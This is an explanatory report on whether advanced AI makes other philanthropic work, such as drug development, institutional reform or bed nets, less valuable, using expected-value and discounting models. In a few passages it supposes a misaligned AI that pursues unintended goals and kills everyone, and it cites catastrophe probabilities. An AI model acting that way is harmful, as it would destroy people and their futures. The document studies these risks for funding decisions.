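# Whether one transformative technology makes other progress matter less

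## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some technologies may be powerful enough to change what most other work is worth, and the usual example is advanced artificial intelligence. A machine that could do most scientific research would eventually produce many of the results scientists now work towards, and a machine that escaped human control could wipe out the benefits of those results. Some people conclude that anyone who wants to improve the long-run future should concentrate on that one technology. Others hold that general scientific, economic and institutional progress still matters most, partly because a society needs it to cope with powerful technologies at all. This philosophical disagreement also affects how people spend money and choose careers.

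Suppose a charitable foundation has $300 million to spend and three proposals to consider. The first is a ten-year programme to develop a drug. The second would improve public institutions, for instance through faster building permits and better ways of choosing which research to fund. The third would pay for research on making advanced AI safe. If nothing like advanced AI were coming, the safety research would be close to worthless, and the foundation would compare the other two proposals as usual. If AI that can design drugs will exist in four years, the drug programme will be less than half finished by then, and the foundation has to ask what the remaining six years of work would add. The value of the institutional reforms is harder to judge, because AI might make them obsolete too, or they might enable a government to handle AI competently.

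### The last invention

In this report, a technology is *dominant* if its effects would be large enough to shape the value of most other work. A technology can have large effects and still not meet this definition. Air conditioning changed where people live, but the prospect of it was no reason to stop a cancer trial. A dominant technology's effects may be good or bad.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic description of such a technology in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far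 behind. Good therefore called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits this paper with the basic argument for what many people now call the singularity.

Good attached a condition that matters as much as the slogan, which is that the machine has to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Another author had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", or about 10^17 pounds. He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

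Good's earlier writing bears on each of the foundation's proposals. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected that machines would take on the hardest problems of science, that medicine would "make giant strides every month", and that human scientists might have to "take a back seat". On that view, a ten-year drug programme has poor prospects, although patients would benefit greatly from the faster progress. He also thought the machines could offer useful political and economic suggestions, which would be needed because the machines themselves would cause problems such as mass unemployment. On safety, Good wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that machines could lead to either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

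His dates were wrong. In the 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and in the 1965 paper he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. A foundation that had dropped its medical research because of those forecasts would have given up decades of new treatments for nothing. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay raises a different doubt, that some scientific problems might take even a very good machine a long time to solve.

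Whether machines designing machines leads to an explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which one parameter determines the outcome. A simplified version is dA/dt = A^φ, where A is the machine's capability and φ measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further gains. If A starts at 1 and φ = 0.5, capability keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 100% per unit of time to 10% after 18 units. If φ = 1.5, capability reaches infinity after 2 units, which in practice means that some limit missing from the equation takes over.

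Davidson and colleagues also built a larger model of the whole economy, in which automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. They reach this figure by assuming that slow progress on tasks only people can do never holds back everything else. They consider such bottlenecks important, so they present their analysis as a claim about what is possible. The result is a reason to take Good's idea seriously, but it is a weak basis for predicting when explosive growth would begin.

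### Why AI is the main candidate

AI has begun to do research, including some of the most difficult. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

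AI also contributes to AI research, the step on which Good's argument depends. According to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the loop Good described is not yet complete. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time, asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

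How much of this carries over to fields where computers can't check the answers is a separate question. The technology people expect to matter most has also changed before. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), an exchange between Clara Collier, editor of *Asterisk*, and Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, Collier recalls an essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about self-replicating nanotechnology and thought people might have to build general AI *sooner* as protection. Crawford takes this as a sign of how hard it is to predict which technology will matter. That is a fair warning, though the case for AI in 2026, unlike the earlier case for nanotechnology, rests on systems already in use.

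### Terms for comparing the options

The drug and the institutional reforms are *broad progress*, meaning general improvement in science, wealth, health, institutions and values that does not aim at any one technology. The safety grant is *targeted work*, which aims to influence how people build, govern or use the dominant technology, for example by testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour before its release. *Arrival* is when the dominant technology can first do the work in question, so it may come much earlier for proving theorems than for running clinical trials.

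The foundation also needs a benchmark. Collier estimates that it takes about $3,000 to save one life by donating to the top charities of GiveWell, which rates charities by cost-effectiveness. At that rate, $300 million would save about 100,000 people.

Now suppose the drug has a one-in-five chance of working and, if it works, would save 30,000 lives a year for twenty years. Its *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is 0.2 × 600,000 = 120,000 lives, which beats the yardstick. But suppose a rival firm would bring an equally good drug to patients five years later. In the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the grant, patients would still have such a drug for fifteen of the twenty years. The grant then adds only 0.2 × 150,000 = 30,000 lives, which makes GiveWell's charities the better buy by a wide margin, even though the drug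 itself is the same.

*Marginal value* is the good done by one more unit of money or effort, given what people already spend. For example, a village's first well helps more than its fifth. Someone can therefore believe that AI is the most important subject and still think the next million dollars should go elsewhere, if people working on AI safety have no good use for it.

Two inputs are *substitutes* if one can do the other's job. For example, a machine that picks out promising molecules can do part of a chemist's job. Inputs are *complements* if having more of either makes the other more useful. A laboratory that can test molecules is more valuable when the machine finds a larger number of promising ones.

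An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Collier has heard conversations about AI risk in which one person meant extinction and another meant a future where AI keeps people on Earth in a lush nature reserve. Both would be existential catastrophes if the reserve were permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not be one, provided the survivors could rebuild.

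*Differential progress* means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Collier's example is pushing society towards vaccines for neglected tropical diseases and away from tools that could help make bioweapons.

### The two camps

Writers who put one technology first mostly come out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good with limited resources. Crawford describes its history as a sequence that began with the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about the distant poor, moved to estimates of lives saved per dollar, and then to concern for the vast number of people who might live in the future. Collier disputes this, saying the strands developed side by side around 2007 to 2009, when Will MacAskill and Toby Ord at Oxford and Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld at GiveWell were working on global poverty, and Eliezer Yudkowsky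 was already debating with the economist Robin Hanson whether superintelligent AI would drive humanity extinct. Long-termists argue that if civilisation could last for millions of years, reaching a given level of wealth a century early matters much less than even slightly improving the chance of having that future at all, so preventing existential catastrophe comes first. Collier is not a long-termist, but she has a similar concern because what people invent within a generation or so may have "an outsize impact on the trajectory of human civilization". That may be the best short statement of the view, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the distant future.

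Progress studies got its name from a 2019 article in *The Atlantic* by the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe. The subtitle of *We Need a New Science of Progress* sums up the programme: "Humanity needs to get better at knowing how to get better." In an excerpt Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution (2019), they define progress as the "combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries, and complain that no broad intellectual movement exists to understand it or speed it up. Part of the motive was fear of a slowdown. Jon Baskin, who interviewed Cowen for *The Point*, connects the proposal to Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, which described the United States as stuck on a "technological plateau". Crawford shares that worry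 and also wants to defend Enlightenment values such as reason, science and liberty. He finds the name "progress studies" too academic for what has become a movement of founders, technologists and policy reformers.

Crawford thinks effective altruists regard progress as nearly unstoppable, while his own side regards it as fragile. Most inventive periods in history died out quickly, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. This difference matters a great deal to the foundation because the value of a grant depends on what would happen without it. A grant for better institutions adds little if science and growth will continue regardless, but it may add a lot if they can stall.

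The camps also disagree about whether to put a probability on AI catastrophe. Crawford says the progress community is inclined to refuse because there are too many unknown unknowns. Collier shares some of his distrust of the figures, but replies that refusing altogether amounts to saying that nobody can tell an imminent upheaval from centuries of business as usual. She seems to be right, at least about funding decisions, because the foundation has to divide its $300 million somehow, and any division treats some futures as more likely than others. Crawford's doubt is still a reason not to give estimates more precise than the evidence supports.

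They agree on more than the labels suggest. Both would rank the Industrial Revolution among the best things that have happened to human beings, though long-termists would also count the hydrogen bomb among the events that mattered most. Crawford accepts that people can and should steer which technologies they create, but complains that he hears differential progress praised in the abstract far more often than he sees anyone work it out for a particular field. He supports thorough testing of AI models before release and monitoring afterwards, but opposes a government agency with the power to approve or block them. Collier calls the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible policy mistake, and can easily imagine people who worry about AI making the same kind of error.

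Effective altruists and the progress community sometimes want to fund the same thing. One example is far-UVC, a germicidal ultraviolet light that might kill airborne viruses indoors. Effective altruists like it as a defence against engineered pandemics. Collier once told friends that the progress community would probably want to fund a study of it too, because ordinary respiratory illness lowers productivity. About two days later, Crawford posted the same argument.

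## Four ways one technology can lower the value of other work

Someone who tells the foundation that AI makes its drug programme pointless could mean four things. AI might find the drug even without the programme. AI might kill the patients it would have treated. The drug might matter to the distant future only through some effect on how AI turns out. Or the drug might be as valuable as ever, but the safety grant more valuable still. People often confuse these claims, and it is easy to refute one and think you have refuted them all.

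### Replaced and cancelled

A technology *replaces* a project if it would later have delivered the same result. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so its value is whatever people gain by having it sooner. If abler minds are on the way, whether machines or enhanced humans, he sees little to gain from settling a timeless question now. He would leave some of those questions to these successors and work in the meantime on making sure that the successors exist. Haggstrom's *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) quotes the passage at length. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives AI safety as an example of a question where an earlier answer matters a lot.

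The Riemann hypothesis is a clear example. Suppose a mathematician was five years from proving it in November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude released a proof that the maintainers of Lean certified. Finishing would then have lost most of its value, though a different proof could still teach people something.

Haggstrom accepts Bostrom's view but notes that it can imply two efforts are worthless individually even when they are valuable together. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem, on the same day. Suppose that without either group the proof would have taken another ten years, and that a second proof adds nothing. Then neither group's work had any value, because the other group would have delivered the proof that day anyway, yet together they brought it forward by ten years. Similarly, a single foundation can reasonably treat its drug as replaceable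 if AI or a rival will find it, but if every funder reasons that way and the AI comes late, nobody has the drug.

A commenter on Haggstrom's post raised another difficulty, that people rarely know when a result will be needed. Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a piece of matrix algebra more than a century old. Finding the theorem fifty years later would have done no harm, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to set priorities under this uncertainty anyway, which seems right.

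AI can replace the drug programme only if it does the whole job, including getting the drug to patients, and does it soon enough that little is lost by waiting. *The future will be weirder than that* extends the claim well beyond research. It criticises animal advocates who plan to train campaigners and policy experts for when cultured meat arrives, on the grounds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything people can do, would be better at campaigning and policy too. This also assumes that someone will set the AI to work for the animals, but the meat industry could use the same AI to campaign for the other side.

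A catastrophe *cancels* a project if it wipes out benefits the project would otherwise have kept producing. Suppose the drug saves a child in 2035, and in 2045 a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, kills everyone. The child has gained ten years and loses the sixty that might have followed. The expected loss depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A 10% chance of catastrophe in 2045 removes 10% of the project's expected benefits after that date and none of the earlier ones.

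Toby Ord estimates a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* gives broader figures: about 4% for human extinction on the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% in a survey of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and 16% from Ord for existential catastrophe of every kind this century. None of these is nearly high enough to make ordinary work worthless. A catastrophe would need a probability of 90% to remove nine-tenths of a project's expected later value. Some people who worry about AI do think catastrophe is about that likely, but they need to argue for that probability, not just point out how terrible extinction would be.

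### Routed through and outweighed

The foundation's institutional reforms might still be doing good in a thousand years. If they do that good only because better institutions led a government to handle AI better, then the reforms' long-run effects are *routed through* AI. This claim doesn't cover short-run effects, such as any effect the reforms have on people who need a building permit next year.

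One argument assumes that the technology will settle the course of the future, so any other influence fades unless it changes how the technology turns out. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) supports this by arguing that AI smarter than people would plausibly also be better at preserving itself and its goals. The aims of human institutions drift as members die and their successors change their minds. A system that could keep the same aims indefinitely might determine how good the future is for as long as the system lasted.

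Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the claim in a 2013 comment on a post by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead had argued that small, lasting improvements in areas such as social norms and political systems might do as much for the far future as preventing a particular catastrophe. Muehlhauser answered that if machine superintelligence is largely inevitable, nearly all of anyone's influence on the far future must come through their influence on how it develops. He also mentioned someone who thought the ripple effects of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation were *more* likely to help with superintelligence than direct research on AI risk was. Muehlhauser found this implausible but admitted that nobody understood such effects well. Two people could therefore accept his claim about superintelligence and still disagree completely about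 where to donate.

A project is *outweighed* if it is worth less than the best targeted work, and this can happen even if AI does nothing to reduce the project's value. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) makes this kind of argument. It uses malaria bednet distribution as a rough upper limit on how much near-term good a given sum can do, then argues that some ways of helping the far future, mostly by reducing existential risk, do more good in expectation. The argument does not assume that bednets become any less valuable.

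Campos and Ace make the same comparison for AI in *Longtermists Should Work on AI*. They reject the advice to spread effort over several plausible causes because they think no other cause has such large upsides and downsides, and that AI work would remain much more valuable than other work even after its returns had diminished. This premise is about marginal value, so whether it holds can change from year to year.

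### Solved if it goes well, pointless if it goes badly

Replacement and cancellation together form a dilemma. If AI goes well, it will cure the diseases and end the poverty that people are working on now. If it goes badly, everyone will be dead and the cures will be of no use. So the drug programme is a waste of money either way. Campos and Ace rely mainly on the comparison above, but they come close to the premise of this argument when they write that AI "will likely either be extremely good or extremely bad".

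The reasoning is valid if those are the only two outcomes, if each is complete, and if each comes soon. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines the first assumption, though its target is Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The paper shows that focusing exclusively on avoiding catastrophe would be justified under a view it calls Dichotomy. On this view, possible futures fall into two clusters, one near zero in value and one very high, with little in between, and no action can move the future outside them.

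The argument uses a short piece of algebra. Let P_b be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if a person does nothing, and K_b the expected value of the future in that case, given that no catastrophe happens. Let P_x and K_x be the same quantities if the person takes action x. The gain from acting is then

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The left-hand term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from making a surviving future better. Under Dichotomy, the right-hand term is always tiny. Now suppose that forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make the future more authoritarian and so permanently 5% worse. If a surviving future without this flaw is worth 100, the left-hand term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the right-hand term is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the government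 would be the right choice under Maxipok, even though it would do net harm of 4.

There are good reasons to expect futures of intermediate value. Different groups might control different parts of the available resources and use them well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the best possible. A permanent dictator could also have any sort of preferences. Forethought's *Better Futures* illustrates the stakes with hypothetical numbers. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10%. So would raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5%, since 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

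A commenter on *Against Maxipok* reasonably defends a weaker version of Dichotomy. The commenter suspects that most things that could permanently make the future worse would leave it less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If so, intermediate futures are possible but uncommon, and concentrating on avoiding the cluster of bad futures is a decent rule.

Even that would not support the dilemma, because the dilemma is about malaria or cancer and Dichotomy is about the total value of the future. One can go well while the other goes badly. AI might lead to an excellent future and still take twenty years to reach malaria patients in remote districts. In Collier's nature reserve, where AI keeps people comfortable on Earth for ever, humanity has lost nearly all its prospects, but a person with cancer would still benefit from the drug.

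Vinding questions the assumption about speed in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, pointing out that AI could come to dominate the future without doing so soon or suddenly. In an earlier essay, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding noted that computing power had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth held steady or fell slightly, and took this as a sign that growth depends on much besides thinking, such as energy and physical equipment. The comparison is weaker now because today's AI can do research, which the computers of those decades could not. It still shows that a huge increase in one input need not speed up everything else. If the change takes decades, a project that produces its benefits in the first few years loses very little of its value.

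### An argument with three premises

In 2025 the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues on the Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reconstructed the general argument behind claims of this kind in order to criticise it. They concede that their version is too strong and leaves "effective" vague. Their version runs as follows.

1. The future's value passes through the AI transition, and other work has no significant effect on the future independently of it.
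2. If that is so, the only effective thing to do is to make the transition go well.
3. The only effective way to make it go well is direct work on AI, such as safety research.

It follows that direct work on AI is the only effective thing to do.

The team answers the first two premises together, arguing that people overestimate the chance of such a tight bottleneck. The premises are most plausible if the transition is a single event, such as one system improving itself until nothing can compete with it. The team thinks AI will more likely bring many changes, spread over years and differing from place to place. For example, research on healthcare infrastructure in a poor country is probably useless if AI transforms that country's options next year, but it could do a great deal of good if the change takes twenty years. They also think it possible that other work will have effects of its own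 that AI never overrides.

The second premise is also weak because a person cured of malaria this year benefits this year, even if everything that matters in a thousand years depends on AI. Moving from "the future's value passes through AI" to "nothing else is effective" requires giving near-term benefits almost no weight next to the far future. Many long-termists hold a view like that, but it is a moral position that facts about AI can't establish.

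The team has two objections to the third premise. First, AI work isn't automatically more valuable than other work. AI's huge, unpredictable effects supposedly make other work futile, but they also make it hard to know whether a given piece of AI work will help. Some AI work may have backfired, since people who feared AI helped to found and fund companies that then sped up its development. Second, work in other fields can help the transition go well, for instance by building habits of international cooperation. The team acknowledges that it hasn't shown such work to be the best way to help.

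The third premise also depends on what counts as work on AI. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges effective altruists to look well beyond traditional safety work, to subjects such as the welfare of AI systems, the character companies give them, and the danger that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. Campos and Ace's much broader list of careers that help with AI includes psychology, fundraising, fiction about AGI, and designing user interfaces for effective altruist organisations. With a definition that broad, the third premise is probably true but excludes little. The institutional reforms, for example, could count as work on AI if the institutions will have to govern it. Under a narrower definition, the argument would require people to give up more, but the premise would be harder to defend.

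### The claim that survives

One commenter thought the team had addressed the wrong argument. The commenter wrote that the main reason people give for prioritising AI is that it is a big deal, so they should help it go better. That argument does not require other work to lose any value. The commenter agreed that much other work looks about as valuable as before, but still found it plausible that targeted AI work is nearly always more valuable.

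Clatterbuck replied that the team had wanted a manageable question, and conceded that the question wouldn't be important if AI always outweighed other projects but never undermined them. Clatterbuck doubts that this holds in general, because some large projects on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects that AI would do little to replace. AI can also make other work more valuable. Making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons is now a good investment but not a great one, because lack of knowledge is the main obstacle for attackers. If AI supplies the knowledge, controlling the ingredients becomes much more important. The commenter was sceptical that this happens often and wanted strong evidence in each case.

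The commenter's logic is right. Showing that bednets will still save lives in 2035 doesn't answer someone who says that safety research will do fifty times more good, so the team's objections to the first two premises don't affect that person's position. The team's doubts about whether AI work achieves anything do affect it, because they lower the estimate of how much good that work does. Differences in what people can do also matter, as commenters told Campos and Ace. A specialist in nuclear weapons might reduce existential risk more by working on nuclear war than by retraining for AI, partly because a nuclear war would also change when and how people build AI.

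Another commenter suggested a middle position, in which AI reduces the expected value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90%. If campaigning against factory farming kept 30% of its value, the loss might still justify moving a lot of money to AI. Clatterbuck accepted that the prospect of AI solving a problem can "take chunks out of the expected value of lots of projects", but did not want to replace one blanket rule with a milder one.

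The middle position is more believable than the extreme one, but its implications depend on how much better the campaign was to begin with. If the campaign was ten times as good as the best AI project, it is still three times as good after losing 70% of its value, but if it was only twice as good, it is now worse than the AI project.

### One project in numbers

All four claims can apply to the same project at once. Suppose a project would do 100 units of good in a world without advanced AI, 10 before the date when AI might arrive and 90 after. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that such AI never arrives, a 60% chance that it arrives, goes well and replaces 80% of the project's later value, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe.

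| Outcome | Probability | Later value kept (out of 90) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival | 30% | 90 | 27 |
| Good arrival | 60% | 18 | 10.8 |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Adding the 10 units from before arrival gives 47.8, so the project has lost a little over half its value, near the bottom of the commenter's range. Of the 52.2 units lost, replacement accounts for 43.2 and cancellation for 9. With these numbers, someone judging whether the project is still worthwhile would learn more from estimating how much of the job AI would do than from refining the probability of catastrophe.

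The timing of the benefits matters just as much. Under the same assumptions, a project that produces 90 units of benefit before the technology arrives and 10 after would keep 94.2 of its 100 units. Bednets, which last about three years, are closer to this pattern, while a ten-year drug programme is closer to the original example. Applying a single discount to all work outside AI would ignore this difference, which is a good reason to side with Clatterbuck against blanket rules.

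The calculation so far leaves out any effect the project has on AI itself. Suppose the project raises the probability of a good arrival by one in a million, perhaps by slightly improving a government that will have to regulate AI, and that a good arrival is worth 10 million units more than a catastrophe. That adds 10 units, for a total of 57.8. This effect is far too small for anyone to detect, but it is worth as much as everything the project achieves before arrival.

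Finally, suppose the best targeted project for the same money improves the odds of a good arrival by 50 in a million, which makes it worth 500. It beats the first project, which is worth 47.8, or 57.8 with its one-in-a-million side effect. It would still win if AI could neither replace nor cancel any of the first project's value, which would then be 100. Replacement and cancellation therefore don't affect the choice, as the commenter argued. They would if the targeted project were worth 60, because it would then beat the discounted project but lose to the undiscounted one. If it were worth 50, the side effect would determine which project to choose.

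To reach 500, the first project would need a side effect of about 45 in a million instead of one in a million. The person who told Muehlhauser that malaria charity does more than AI research to help with superintelligence was in effect claiming that bednets had the larger side effect, and neither effect is easy to measure.

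## How much a project is worth if the technology will later do the same job

A project that AI will one day replace still does good until then. How much good depends on when the project starts helping people, how long the help lasts, and how soon AI is likely to do the same job. A short formula combines these factors and gives very different values for projects that look alike.

### A formula for replacement

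Suppose a project starts today and produces the same benefit b, such as 100 lives saved, every year forever. The foundation counts later benefits for somewhat less than earlier ones, perhaps because plans tend to go wrong over time for reasons unrelated to AI. The *discount rate* r is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At r = 2%, a benefit 35 years away counts for about half as much as one today. The discounted benefits over all future years add up to b/r, which at 2% is 50 times the yearly benefit.

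Now suppose that AI does the project's whole job from the moment it arrives. Let λ be the chance that it arrives in any given year if it hasn't already, and assume that this chance is constant. The probability that AI still hasn't arrived after t years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If λ is 10%, that probability is 90% after one year, 61% after five and 37% after ten.

The project adds something only in the years before arrival. Each future year's benefit therefore shrinks twice, by e^(−rt) for discounting and by e^(−λt) for the chance that AI has already taken over. Adding up all the years gives

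V = ∫₀^∞ b × e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) dt = b/(r + λ).

The yearly chance that AI arrives, λ, adds to the discount rate, r. With r = 2% and λ = 10%, the project's value falls from 50 years' worth of benefit to 8.3, about 17% of what it would be worth without AI. For a more patient foundation with r = 1%, the project is worth only 9% of what it would be without AI, because more of its value lay in distant years, when AI will almost certainly have arrived.

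Complete and instant replacement is a strong assumption. Let s be the share of the problem that AI eventually solves, and let L be the rollout delay, the number of years between AI's arrival and the time its solution reaches the people the project serves. AI then takes away a share s of the benefits, starting L years after it arrives. Valued at that moment, the lost benefits are worth s × b/r. To value them today, multiply by e^(−rL) for the rollout and by λ/(λ + r), which is the average discount for the uncertain wait until arrival. Dividing by the original value b/r gives

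fraction kept = 1 − s × e^(−rL) × λ/(λ + r).

If AI solves half the problem (s = 0.5) after a ten-year rollout (L = 10), the project keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.83, or about 66%, of its value. Most of the increase from 17% comes from the lower s. Halving s without any delay would give 58%, while a ten-year delay with complete replacement would give only 32%. The size of s varies greatly from problem to problem.

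For medicine, L could easily be ten years. In its *Request for Proposals* on global health in a world transformed by AI, the large American funder Coefficient Giving expects AI to speed up the design of molecules far more than clinical trials, regulatory review or manufacturing. It therefore wants to pay for trial networks and regulatory capacity in poorer countries now, because these take years to build.

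### Lead time and duration

The formula assumes a permanent benefit that starts today, but the same reasoning applies to benefits that start later or end sooner. Suppose a programme's permanent benefit starts in ten years. There is a 37% chance that AI hasn't arrived by then, and if it hasn't, the programme is in the same position as a permanent project starting today, which keeps 17% of its value. Multiplying the two shows that the programme keeps about 6%. Bed nets, which last three years, keep 87% of their value, because AI would have to arrive and deal with malaria almost at once to make them unnecessary.

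| Project (r = 2%, λ = 10%) | What AI does | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent benefit starting now | Replaces it on arrival | 17% |
| Permanent benefit starting now | Solves half the problem, ten years after arrival | 66% |
| Permanent benefit starting in year 10 | Replaces it on arrival | 6% |
| Drug that takes ten years to develop and helps for twenty | Replaces it on arrival | 17% |
| The same drug | Replaces it ten years after arrival | 46% |
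| Bed nets lasting three years | Replaces them on arrival | 87% |

The two rows for the drug show why a project with a long lead time can still have value. If AI could design an equally good drug on the day AI arrived, but that drug also needed ten years of trials and approvals, the foundation's programme would keep its head start.

None of these calculations depends on which cause a project belongs to. Bed nets and a malaria vaccine that is ten years from approval fight the same disease, but the prospect of AI barely changes the value of the nets and could remove most of the vaccine's value. A funder who wants to know how AI affects a portfolio should therefore sort the projects by when they will produce benefits before sorting them by cause.

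In an internal document, GiveWell (2020) set a discount rate of 4% for future gains in income. Of this, 1.7% allows for people becoming richer over time and 0.9% for side benefits of having money earlier, such as better nutrition. The remaining 1.4% is a λ, since it allows for the yearly chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major economic change stops the expected benefits from appearing.

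Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a group that analyses charities, calculated how raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% would affect the estimated cost-effectiveness of three charities that help people in poor countries. The estimate would fall by 17.4% for Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms, by 4.8% for the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, and by 2.3% for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. Deworming is the most sensitive because, as *GiveWell misuses discount rates* explains, its estimated benefits come mainly from higher earnings over several decades of adult life. Bed nets are less sensitive partly because GiveWell chooses not to discount deaths averted.

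A λ of 1.4% looks low in 2026. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* converts forecasts of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive into yearly chances. If there is an even chance of arrival within 18 years and x is the chance each year, then (1 − x)^18 = 0.5, so x is 3.8%. Allowing for other upheavals, the essay tries a total discount rate of 7%, which cuts the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a median arrival date of 2038 in *Broad Timelines*, which implies a yearly chance of 5.6% by the same method. In January 2026, an evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, recommended raising GiveWell's rate only to 4.3%, while noting enormous uncertainty (*Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"*).

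The higher figures may still be too high for this purpose. A commenter on the TAI essay pointed out that AI could take years after its arrival to have much effect on the poorest countries, and the essay's author agreed that this weakened the conclusion. For a deworming charity, the relevant date is when AI changes a farmer's income, which could be long after the technology is announced.

### Where the formula goes wrong

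Assuming a constant λ causes the largest errors. Ord's 80% range for arrival runs from 3 years to 100. A constant yearly chance with the same median would put the upper end at about 40 years, so it leaves out most of the futures in which AI comes late.

Those futures matter a lot for slow projects. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average is still 10%, but a permanent benefit keeps 50% of its value in one case and 10% in the other, for an average of 30% instead of 17%. A funder with this uncertainty should also update its estimate over time. If ten years pass without AI, the probability that λ is 2% rises from one half to about 83%. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* acknowledges that a proper model would replace the constant rate with a year-by-year probability of a major change.

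The technology will also arrive gradually. Ord compares this to hikers climbing into a cloud, who notice a haze, then thicker mist, and can't say when they entered. AI already proves theorems, but it doesn't run a clinical trial from start to finish. This is a smaller problem for the arithmetic. If AI takes over its half of the work evenly over twenty years, the project keeps almost exactly the same value as it would if AI took over that half suddenly after ten. The foundation therefore needs only a reasonable guess at the average delay for each kind of work.

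A saved life needs different treatment. If a bed net saves a two-year-old next year and AI eradicates malaria eight years later, the ten-year-old is still alive because of the net, even though AI has made later nets unnecessary. The formula should therefore use the date of the rescue, and only a catastrophe can take away the years of life that follow. The commenter who raised the rollout delay suggested discounting life-saving work only for the risk of catastrophe, and added that a life saved now might be worth more if AI later makes lives longer or better.

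Some projects produce benefits that grow over time. Suppose two training programmes each produce one unit of benefit a year at first. One continues at that rate, while the other's benefit grows by 10% a year because its graduates teach others. Over twenty years, with r = 2% and λ = 10%, the steady programme keeps 46% of its original value and the growing one keeps only 33%, because more of its benefit comes late. But the growing programme is still worth more than twice as much, at 16.5 units against 7.6. A project can therefore lose a larger share of its value to AI than the alternatives do and still be the best one available.

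Ord gives two examples from his own career. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, because he thought AI might come too soon for it to matter, but he is glad he wrote it. Ord chose these successes with hindsight, so they don't show that slow projects usually succeed, but they illustrate what a funder would lose by refusing every project that takes more than a few years.

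### When starting later means finishing sooner

Expecting better technology can also be a reason to postpone a project. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when an astronomer should put off a long computation and buy a faster computer later.

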